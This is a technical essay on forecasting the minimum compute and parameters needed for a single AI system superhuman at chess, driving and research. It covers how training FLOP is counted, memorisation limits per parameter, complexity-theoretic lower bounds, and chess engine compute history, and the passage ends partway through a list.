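# Forecasting the minimum compute for one AI system that is superhuman at chess, driving and research

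## What is being forecast and how compute is counted

A minimum-compute forecast is an estimate of the least calculation, or the smallest model, with which a computer program could reach a stated level of ability. A hard case is a single AI system that plays chess better than any person, drives more safely than people do, and does research at or above the level of an expert. It is an open question whether there is a number of arithmetic operations, or of adjustable numbers inside the model, below which no single system can do all three, and whether anyone could predict that number.

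A minimum amount of compute exists if the task is possible at all. Operations come in whole numbers, and any collection of whole numbers has a smallest member, so at least one of the programs that would succeed uses the fewest operations. This argument doesn't show how large the minimum is, and the first difficulty in finding it is how to count operations.

### Operations, rates and parameters

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A FLOP figure is a total, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is a rate, like kilometres per hour. *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* (Liu, 2023) gives the top speed of Nvidia's A100, a chip for AI work, as 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An A100 running at this speed for a day would complete about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For research, the total is mostly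 enough. For driving, the rate also matters, because a car that takes a minute to work out what a pedestrian is doing is useless, even if it needs few operations to do so.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI models. Training sets their values. Many recent language models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token (a word or part of one). Beam, a model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters in total but uses 23.4 billion for any one token, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam would therefore meet a forecast of "at least 100 billion parameters" only if the forecast counted total parameters rather than those used per token.

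Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model performs each time it runs, for example per chess move or per second of driving.

### Two ways to count training compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes two approaches in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. One estimates compute from the model's design and the amount of data, and the other from the chips and how long they ran.

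For a language model the first approach comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is 2 × 3, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues write it out in their summary of the method. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Learning also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. In use there is no backward pass, so inference costs only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For a mixture of experts, P means the parameters active for each token. (Sevilla and colleagues actually count connections. In a language model that comes to much the same thing, but in many image networks one parameter serves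 a large number of connections, and the short formula then gives far too low a figure.)

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another model in the annex has only 600 million parameters, about a sixth as many, but took nearly twice the compute, about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The minimum parameter count and the minimum compute are therefore separate forecasts, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

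The second approach multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large training runs. For another model in the annex, the developers reported 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The European Commission assumed a utilisation of 50 per cent, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The 30 per cent that Sevilla and colleagues recommend for large language models would give about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

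### When the two methods disagree

In principle both methods measure the same thing, but their results can differ widely. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Thomson Reuters further trained an existing open model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and other professional work. The team used the hardware method throughout and reported 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger of its two models, more than half of it from "continual pre-training" on legal, news and general text. The report also gives the 6 × P × D formula as a cross-check, but not its result. The table calculates that result from the report's inputs and compares it with the same calculation for Beam.

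| | Thomson, continual pre-training | Beam, pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 200 billion | 23.8 trillion |
| **6 × P × D** | **2.0 × 10²² FLOP** | **3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP** |
| Chips | 128 | 6,144 |
| Running time | 11.8 days | 21.9 days |
| Peak speed per chip | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 85% | 18%, for the 77% of the time that was productive |
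| **N × L × H × U** | **2.5 × 10²³ FLOP** | **3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP** |
| Second result ÷ first | 12 | 1.1 |

For Thomson, the hardware figure is twelve times the operation count, probably because the 85 per cent utilisation figure is too high. If the 17 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens are right, the chips ran at about 7 per cent of their peak. That is low but believable, since Beam's chips ran at 21 per cent at their steadiest and 7.7 per cent in a later stage with very long inputs. A figure of 85 per cent would be extraordinary. Chen and colleagues took it from measurements on their smaller model, and they may have measured the share of time the chips were busy, which is a poor guide to how much useful arithmetic the chips did.

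Beam's two figures agree to within a tenth, but they are not independent. Reflection calculates utilisation from six operations per active parameter per token, so the second formula already includes the first. An outsider who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed Epoch AI's usual utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, would have estimated Beam's compute at 8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two to four times too high. The Commission asks developers to estimate compute to within 30 per cent, but a factor of two or three is more realistic for anyone outside the company.

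### What belongs in the total

Thomson was built from Qwen3.5-397B, but its figure of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP excludes the compute used to create Qwen. A forecast of the minimum can't leave this out, because it would badly underestimate the compute behind an ability when another developer had supplied most of it. Under the Commission's rules for the largest models, developers should count the compute behind any weights (parameter values) they start from and the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples. They may exclude failed experiments and, in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent. The distillation exemption may suit a regulator, but a small distilled model can inherit abilities that took a great deal of compute to create, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count the parent's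 compute. That decision could change the estimate by orders of magnitude.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and learns from their scores, needs a different formula. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) gives C ≈ 2 × N × D_gen + 6 × N × D_train, where N here is the number of parameters, D_gen the tokens the model generates and D_train the tokens it learns from. If the model learns from only one attempt in ten, generating the attempts takes 20 operations per parameter for every token it learns from, and learning takes 6. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. Reflection ran Beam's main reinforcement learning stage on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is more than twice the chip-days of pre-training. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ figure includes none of this stage's compute.

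### Three meanings of "minimum"

Suppose the counting problems were solved. People would still talk past each other, because three different quantities go by the name of minimum.

- The **absolute minimum** is the least compute with which any possible program could do the task, whether or not anyone can find that program.
- The **minimum with known methods** is the least compute that suffices with the methods available at a stated date.
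- The **compute of the first success** is what the first system to pass all three tests in fact used.

The first success uses methods that exist on the day, so it cannot use less compute than the minimum with known methods on that day, which in turn cannot be less than the absolute minimum. The absolute minimum never changes. For training compute it may even be close to zero, since a program whose parameters happened to be right from the start would need no training. The compute used by the first success is also fixed once that success has happened. The minimum with known methods, however, falls quickly. One estimate collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central rate, a task that needs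 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 5 × 10²⁴ in three years.

The first system to succeed can use far more compute than the minimum needed with the methods known at the time. A developer who does not know where the threshold lies has little reason to approach it in small steps. If each generation of models uses ten times the compute of the last, and one generation narrowly fails, the next may overshoot the threshold by nearly a factor of ten for that reason alone. The first system would probably also be a general one, trained in translation, legal drafting and many other skills that this forecast does not require. Its developers will usually not yet have had time to find out which parts of their recipe they could have skipped.

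The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. So by the time of GPT-5, reaching GPT-4.5's level of ability took less compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.5. It is harder to know how much of that saving was already possible when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and how much depended on later discoveries. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies other models, not only OpenAI's, that match earlier ones with less training compute.

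### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose someone packs for a week away and fits everything into a 40-litre bag. Since 40 litres is enough, it is an upper bound on the space the trip requires. A better packer might roll the shirts and need only 30. If the first person tries a 25-litre bag and fails, that doesn't establish 25 litres as a lower bound, because another way of packing might work. A lower bound has to hold for every way of packing. If the luggage includes a rigid 8-litre camera case, nobody could fit it into a 7-litre bag, so 8 litres is a true lower bound, though not a very useful one.

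Building systems can only give upper bounds on the minimum compute. If a system passes all three tests after 10²⁶ FLOP of training, then 10²⁶ FLOP is enough. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP fails, a different program might still succeed within the same budget. To show that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little, someone would have to rule out every program within that budget, including those nobody has thought of, and there is no obvious way to do this for abilities as loosely defined as research.

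### Who wants the number, and how to go about it

People who forecast AI timelines want to know the minimum compute because it lets them estimate when an ability will arrive from the growth in compute budgets. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the International AI Safety Report's figures. If an ability needed 1,000 times the compute of today's largest run, that growth alone would supply it in a little over four years. If better methods also cut the requirement threefold each year, it would take about two and a half years, and a twelvefold error like the one in the Thomson figures would shift the date by eleven months. The minimum also matters to people who write legal compute thresholds, because a threshold set above what a dangerous model requires will miss that model. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the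 compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The forecast itself breaks into steps, and the order matters because each step depends on the ones before it:

1. Fix the quantity: parameters or operations, training or inference, which costs belong in the total, and which of the three minimums is meant.
2. Find out what such counts can rule out by proof alone, before any guessing.
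3. Estimate the requirement for chess, then for driving, then for research, where the evidence is thinnest and some forecasters fall back on comparisons with the human brain.
4. Combine the three estimates, which means deciding what counts as one system.
5. Write the result down with a date, a range and a test for each ability, so that other people can later check whether it was right.

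## What parameter counts and operation counts can rule out

A network is too small for a task if it can't store the information the task requires. An 8-bit parameter can take 256 values, so a network with P such parameters has 256ᴾ possible settings and can store at most 8P bits, however it is trained. With 16-bit parameters, the limit is 16P bits.

### How much a parameter holds in practice

Trained networks store far less than the ceiling. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on up to 20 million made-up biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random from fixed lists, which made the information easy to count. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, each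 biography contains about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. At 2 bits per parameter, 20 million biographies, or about 950 million bits, would fill a model of about 480 million parameters.

The models had to see each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter, and when seven-eighths of the training text was also junk, it fell by a further factor of 20. For mixture-of-experts models, the relevant count is total parameters. A model with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, but its capacity fell by only a factor of 1.3.

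Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored them. For example, 100 coin flips contain 100 bits. If a trained model gives each correct flip a probability of 90 per cent, someone who has the model needs only about 15 more bits to write down the sequence, so the model holds the other 85. Morris and colleagues enlarged the set of strings until the total number of bits stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the size of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

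At this rate, a model that must store B bits of facts for a task needs at least B / 3.6 parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The table shows how many parameters 14 billion bits would fill. Its top row comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which repeated the random-data measurement on a different family of very small networks.

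| Source of the rate | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 14 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random data, another network family | 0.8 | 17.5 billion |
| Invented biographies | 2 | 7 billion |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.9 billion |
| Ceiling for 16-bit parameters | 16 | 0.9 billion |

Only the bottom row is a proof. The other rows record what particular training methods achieved, and a better method might store more per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models can store at most 2 bits per parameter, but a year later Morris and colleagues reported a higher figure. So B / 3.6 is best read as an estimate of the minimum with known methods.

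*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the usual range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses it to infer the size of a model, when the developer has not disclosed it, from the obscure facts the model can recall. For a minimum-compute forecast, though, storing the knowledge requires few parameters. Beam, with 501.3 billion parameters, could store Wikipedia and the textbooks more than fifty times over, even after accounting for the capacity lost by using a mixture-of-experts design.

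### Ways around the storage limit

The limit applies only to facts the network itself has to store. A small model with a search tool can look facts up instead. The fourteen billion bits still have to be stored somewhere, but they take up 1.75 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A forecast that counts only parameters will leave this storage out.

A system can work out some facts when it needs them. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" Storing the 31-digit answer by rote would take about 100 bits, but a model that has learned to multiply can work it out, along with the answers to endless similar questions. The B in the formula should therefore be the length of the shortest program that could regenerate the facts, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. No general procedure can compute this length. A good compression method shows that a body of knowledge fits into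 a given number of bits, but a better method might always use fewer. Both experiments avoided this problem by using random data, for which the number of bits is known in advance. Nobody knows B for the knowledge that research or driving requires, and the estimate for Wikipedia is only an upper bound.

External memory that a system can write to as well as read weakens the lower limit on parameter count further. A small network can keep and revise notes as it works through a problem too large to hold at once. In the extreme case it acts like a computer's processor, a simple fixed device that can run any program that fits in memory along with its working notes. Alan Turing described such a universal machine in 1936. With enough memory and time, then, almost no parameter count is too small in principle. But a very small network would need a great many more operations, so operation counts may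 provide a useful lower bound.

### Hard problems and single cases

Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation problems require, includes a theorem about chess. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that if chess is extended to a board of n × n squares, any program that can work out which side wins from any given position needs time that grows exponentially with n.

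The theorem implies nothing about the difficulty of ordinary chess, because it describes how difficulty grows as n increases without limit, and ordinary chess is the single case n = 8. A program could store a table of the best move for every position on every board up to 8 × 8 without contradicting the theorem, since the growth could begin at larger boards. Such a table would be far too big to build, but it would answer each position with one lookup and hardly any arithmetic. The theorem also concerns perfect play, which is more than a program needs to beat every human.

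The compute needed to master a game can grow exponentially with board size and still be small for a particular board. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained neural networks to play it on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, yet a network trained on a single graphics card learned to play the 9 × 9 game perfectly in a little under three hours.

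The same thing happens with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places. It belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes one case, a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. Three months later, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528, and by May 2004 they had raised that lower bound to 855,597. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine. So it is possible to prove a lower bound for a single finite case, but this case had fixed distances and unambiguous rules.

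Decades of failure to find a faster method don't prove that none exists. For about half a century, computer scientists conjectured that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes time close to n², and that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes time close to n³. In October 2026, methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995 refuted both conjectures, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any method for 3-SAT, a central logic problem, has to be. Lance Fortnow expects no practical benefit, and predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that no version of the new method will ever beat the programs that engineers already use for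 such problems. Growth rates are a poor guide to how long particular cases take, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy at the size that matters, and a method that is faster on enormous inputs can be useless on real ones.

### What a proved lower bound looks like

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Compute forecasts are measured in FLOP, which are also additions and multiplications, so this is about the closest mathematical result to a lower bound in those units.

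The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a matrix, a square table of numbers, into one number. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both combine many products, but only the determinant subtracts some of them. A 13 × 13 matrix already gives more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Shortcuts can compute the determinant of an n × n matrix without writing out all these products, using a number of operations that grows roughly as n³. The new theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent.

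To prove this, one has to consider every possible "algebraic circuit", meaning every list of additions and multiplications that starts from the matrix entries and constants and may reuse earlier results. Anthropic's version, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that any circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs at least about

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

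operations, where c is some positive constant. This eventually exceeds n², n³ and every other fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so the gap between the two bounds is still vast.

"Eventually" matters here as well, because a theorem that settles a question open since the 1970s can still imply almost nothing about any matrix that someone would want to use. Suppose that c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the formula then gives 2.9 million operations, less than three times the number of entries in the matrix. The bound exceeds n³ only when the matrix has more than 134 million rows. If c were 0.1, the formula would give about four operations for the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

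A result from the same week is stronger in that it has no unknown constant, so it gives a number for any matrix size. OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices requires at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices need at least 67 million multiplications or divisions, while the method taught in school uses 69 billion.

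Neural networks spend most of their operations on multiplying matrices, but the theorem on matrix multiplication does not set a lower bound for AI. It applies to computing the exact product of any two matrices. A driving program does not have to multiply matrices at all, and if it does, an approximate answer may be enough. The proof also assumes that the program treats each number as a single unit to add, subtract, multiply or divide. A computer can also work on the individual bits of a number, and Gasarch notes that there is no such proof for programs that do this.

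The larger obstacle is defining the task. To prove that 67 million operations are necessary, a mathematician shows that every smaller circuit gives a wrong answer for some input. "Wrong" has a precise meaning here because each pair of matrices has exactly one product. Safe driving has no such formula, and many different ways of steering and braking would be acceptable. A lower bound would have to hold for whichever of them takes the fewest operations. A correct output is even harder to define for research.

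A fixed test, such as 1,000 recorded traffic scenes with a list of acceptable responses to each, would make the minimum compute well defined, but a program could pass it by storing 1,000 answers. Using new scenes each time would prevent this, but the minimum would no longer be exactly defined because the result would depend on which scenes occur.

Resolving P versus NP, the best-known open question in the field, would not change this. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and it remained open on 3 December 2026. VP ≠ VNP does not settle it, since ordinary programs may be more powerful than algebraic circuits. A proof that P and NP differ would be another theorem about how computation grows with problem size. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that such a proof would involve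 showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails on some hard problem, and that every other efficient algorithm fails too. He adds that neural networks could still work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

### Exchanging training for search

Even with exactly defined tasks, a forecaster would face another problem, because a system can use less of one kind of compute by using more of another. Jones measured this trade-off for the board game Hex. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, helped by a search that looks ahead through possible moves. He then varied how far some of the networks could search on the 9 × 9 board, from 1 position per move to 512. More search made the same network stronger. At equal strength, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play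 by a factor of about 15. The trade-off ended at one position per move, where the search could not be reduced further.

As a formula, if T is training compute and I is compute per move, players of equal strength lie on the curve

I = K / T^1.18

where K depends on the strength. The exponent is 1.18 because 10^1.18 is about 15. This makes it possible to ask which combination is cheapest overall. A system that plays M moves in its lifetime uses T + M × I in total, and a little calculus puts the minimum at T = 1.18 × M × I, where training costs slightly more than all the play put together. If the system is going to play 100 times as many moves, the best amount of training rises about eightfold and the compute per move falls to about a twelfth. The minimum total therefore depends on how much use the system will get as well as on how well it has to play.

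Jones's rate of 10 for 15 comes only from Hex, on a board small enough for perfect play, and it is uncertain how far the rate extends beyond that game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work on Connect Four and Pentago in which playing strength rose with training compute in a similar way, but that work is evidence only about training compute.

Language models make a similar exchange when they reason at length or try a problem several times. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. In 22 attempts, it has a 90 per cent chance of being right at least once. Because inference compute is proportional to parameter count, those 22 attempts use as many operations as one equally long attempt by a model 22 times larger. If the larger model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the two systems have the same ability and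 use the same number of operations, but their parameter counts differ by a factor of 22.

Repeated attempts help the small model only if it has some chance of success and there is a way to tell which attempt was right. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof with little compute, but testing a proposed drug may require a clinical trial.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, put such calculations into a general framework. They treat answering a question as a random path through a network of skills that the model acquired in training. From this they derive formulas for the chance of success and the compute required under different strategies, such as one long chain of reasoning, a majority vote or picking the best of many attempts. Which strategy needs the least compute depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. The theory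 reproduces patterns already seen in experiments, such as accuracy tending to rise by equal amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. This is encouraging, though it is a weaker test than predicting something new. The theory also doesn't provide a universal rate for trading training compute against inference compute, like the one Jones measured for a single game.

Long chains of reasoning also cost more than the usual figure of 2 FLOP per parameter per token suggests. Each new token has to be compared with the tokens before it, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the cost per token as

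2 × N + 2 × (layers) × (width) × (context length)

where N is the number of parameters, width is the size of the output of the network's comparison step, and context length is the number of tokens so far. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the second term overtakes the first after about 61,000 tokens. From there on, a small model that makes up for its size by thinking longer pays more and more for each additional token.

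### A bound on one measure when the others are free

A system uses at least four resources: parameters, training compute, inference compute and external storage. If a forecast gives a minimum for one and leaves the others unlimited, that minimum is the lowest value in any workable combination, however much of the others it requires. The minimum parameter count could come from a tiny network with a huge memory and a great deal of time. The minimum inference compute could come from a giant table of chess moves. The minimum training compute could be zero, as it was for chess programs that relied on hand-written rules and searched more than 100 million positions a second.

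These minima are real, but no single system achieves them all. A system that combined few parameters, little training and hardly any inference may be impossible.

A lower bound becomes informative when it fixes the other budgets. For stored facts this is easy to write down. If the system may use S bits of external storage, and its parameters have 16 bits each, then

P ≥ (B − S) / 16

If B is 14 billion bits and the system has no external storage, it needs at least 875 million parameters. Attaching a 1.75-gigabyte file lowers that bound to zero, because the file can hold all 14 billion bits. A forecast of "at least 875 million parameters" that doesn't mention storage would therefore be wrong for a system with such a file.

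Chess, driving and research set these budgets in different ways. A chess clock limits the search for each move. A car has a fraction of a second to respond, so it cannot make up for a weak network with hours of computation. A research system can take weeks and use a whole library, so it has the most room to exchange one kind of compute for another. A bound on any single measure is therefore weakest for research.

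## Estimating the compute for superhuman chess

Programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, so there are many upper bounds on the compute needed for superhuman chess. To use them, a forecaster first has to decide how strong a program must be to count as better than any person, and chess ratings are less helpful for this than they seem.

### Where to set the bar

The Elo system predicts results from differences in rating. If a player's rating is R and the opponent's is Q, the player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

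E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R) / 400))

A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91 per cent. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a group would not change them. Ratings can therefore be compared only among players who have played each other or are linked through common opponents.

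The highest official chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, but a system rated above that isn't necessarily superhuman, because its rating can depend on which opponents it plays. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind network with 270 million parameters, trained to choose moves without looking ahead. The network reached a rating of 2895 over 174 fast ("blitz") games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 over 228 games mostly against other programs.

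Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. First, people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing won games. When several moves all look certain to win, it can switch between plans until it loses the advantage. Second, people and programs on Lichess mostly play their own kind, so the two rating scales may not match. Third, the network occasionally makes a tactical mistake, which a program exploits more reliably than a person does.

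In a separate tournament between programs, with ratings tied to that 2299, the engine Leela Chess Zero was rated 2858. By the Elo formula, Leela should take 96 per cent of the points against the 270-million-parameter network. Yet if a forecast's only criterion were "Elo above 2882", the network would qualify because of its rating against people, and Leela would not.

The time control matters too, because a grandmaster plays much better with three minutes per move than in blitz, while the network takes about a twentieth of a second per move and would gain nothing from a slower game. Ruoss and colleagues claim grandmaster strength for the network, which is below superhuman, and the network had some help. Ordinary code supplied the list of legal moves, and when the five best moves all looked more than 99 per cent certain to win, the strong engine Stockfish chose among them. A sensible bar for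 the forecast is an expected score above one half against the best living player, in games with about three minutes per move.

### From Deep Blue to a slow PC

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, sets the first upper bound on the compute needed. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips and searched more than 100 million positions a second. At three minutes per move, that is at least 1.8 × 10¹⁰ positions per move.

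Later programs needed far fewer. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the LessWrong contributor hippke (2021) looks back on a 2020 experiment with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. hippke slowed the engine down by limiting how many positions it could search, and had it play faster copies of itself and some older programs. hippke then converted the number of positions into processor speed and then into a year, and found that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a home computer on sale in 1994.

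The test was not run on an actual 486. The test machine gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had, but extra memory seems to add only a few Elo points to this engine's rating. The conversion to processor speed was probably a bigger source of error. In benchmarks, a modern processor searches about 47 positions a second for each million instructions per second of rated speed, while a 1990s Pentium searches about 20, so the calculation overestimated the speed of old machines by more than a factor of two.

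In 2021 hippke repeated the experiment with a series of matches at shorter and shorter thinking times. In each match, Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half the thinking time. hippke took the rating of the version with the most time, 3302, from a public list of engines. Each row of the table below has a quarter of the compute of the row above it.

| Positions per move | Elo | Average loss per halving since the row above |
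|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 17 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 32 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 88 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 114 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 182 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 268 |

Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2860. Interpolating between the rungs puts Stockfish 8 at that level when it searches about 85,000 positions per move, about 200,000 times fewer than Deep Blue searched. The two programs don't do exactly the same work on each position, but that difference can hardly account for a factor of 200,000.

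The true requirement may be lower still, because matches between versions of one engine exaggerate differences in strength. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 13 was 631 points ahead of version 3, but on a list with many different engines, the lead was 379. If hippke's ladder exaggerates differences by the same ratio, Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov at about 23,000 positions per move. The ratings also come from games between programs, so placing Kasparov at 2860 on the same scale is an assumption. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of positions per move.

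The year is even less certain. hippke's revised date for Kasparov-level play was 1997, with an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. The ladder assumes 22.5 seconds per move, so searching 85,000 positions per move requires about 3,800 positions a second. In a classical game with three minutes per move, 470 a second would be enough, and a 386 from 1989 searches about 1,000.

### Chess with hardly any floating-point operations

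Stockfish 8 stores the board as 64-bit integers and scores positions with integers, so it does almost no floating-point arithmetic and its inference compute in FLOP is close to zero. Its training compute is also close to zero, because people wrote its rules for judging positions. A forecast that superhuman chess takes "at least X FLOP" is therefore false for almost any X.

Counting instructions of every kind gives a more useful figure. Stockfish 8 searches 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium, which can execute at most two instructions per clock cycle. Each position therefore takes at most about 24,000 instructions, and a move of Kasparov's standard, which requires searching 85,000 positions, takes at most about 2 billion.

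The near-zero training figure also leaves out much of the computing used to develop the engine. The Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 proposed improvements a year. If each core executes three billion instructions a second, 1,000 to 10,000 cores execute roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ instructions a year. Most of the proposals fail. The European Commission's rules for counting training compute would exclude the failed experiments, but the engine would be weaker without the search that found the successful changes.

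### How fast better programs reduced the requirement

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments to measure how fast chess software improved. From some of hippke's results, he calculated that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that win by much more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software. But he pointed out that software contributed more if the target is the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any computer.

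*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) measures how much modern hardware improves Rebel 6, from a series of engines that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Stockfish won all 1,000 games of a first match, which was too one-sided to measure the gap. In a longer run of 1,911 games on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which puts it 941 ± 63 Elo points behind. Stockfish 13 rates 3630 at that speed, so Rebel rates 2689 on modern hardware. It rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, which means that about 200 times the compute improved it by only 274 points.

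The software gain from Rebel to Stockfish 13 depends on the playing strength at which it is measured. To play at Rebel's modern level, Stockfish 13 needed 20,000 positions per move and Rebel needed 16 million, a factor of 800. To reach Stockfish's level, Rebel would have to make up 941 points. It had gained about 36 points for each doubling of compute, so at that rate it would need another 26 doublings, or about 70 million times more compute. The true figure would be higher because each doubling gains less than the one before.

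The share of the rating gain that hippke attributes to better programs also depends on the length of the period. It is about half over ten years and nearly four-fifths over twenty-five. A single rate of algorithmic progress, like the halving times that forecasters quote for language models, therefore needs to be given with the level of performance it applies to. For chess, the natural level is Kasparov's, where better software has helped less than it has at the top of today's rating lists.

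### Networks that learn the game

Neural networks are a better guide to the compute needed to learn chess, because they use floating-point arithmetic and their training is documented. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. They trained networks of 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To play, a network scores each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the highest-scoring one.

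Training ran for 10 million steps, with 4,096 examples per step and 79 tokens per example, which makes 3.2 × 10¹² tokens. The formula 6 × P × D gives:

- 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the network with 9 million parameters
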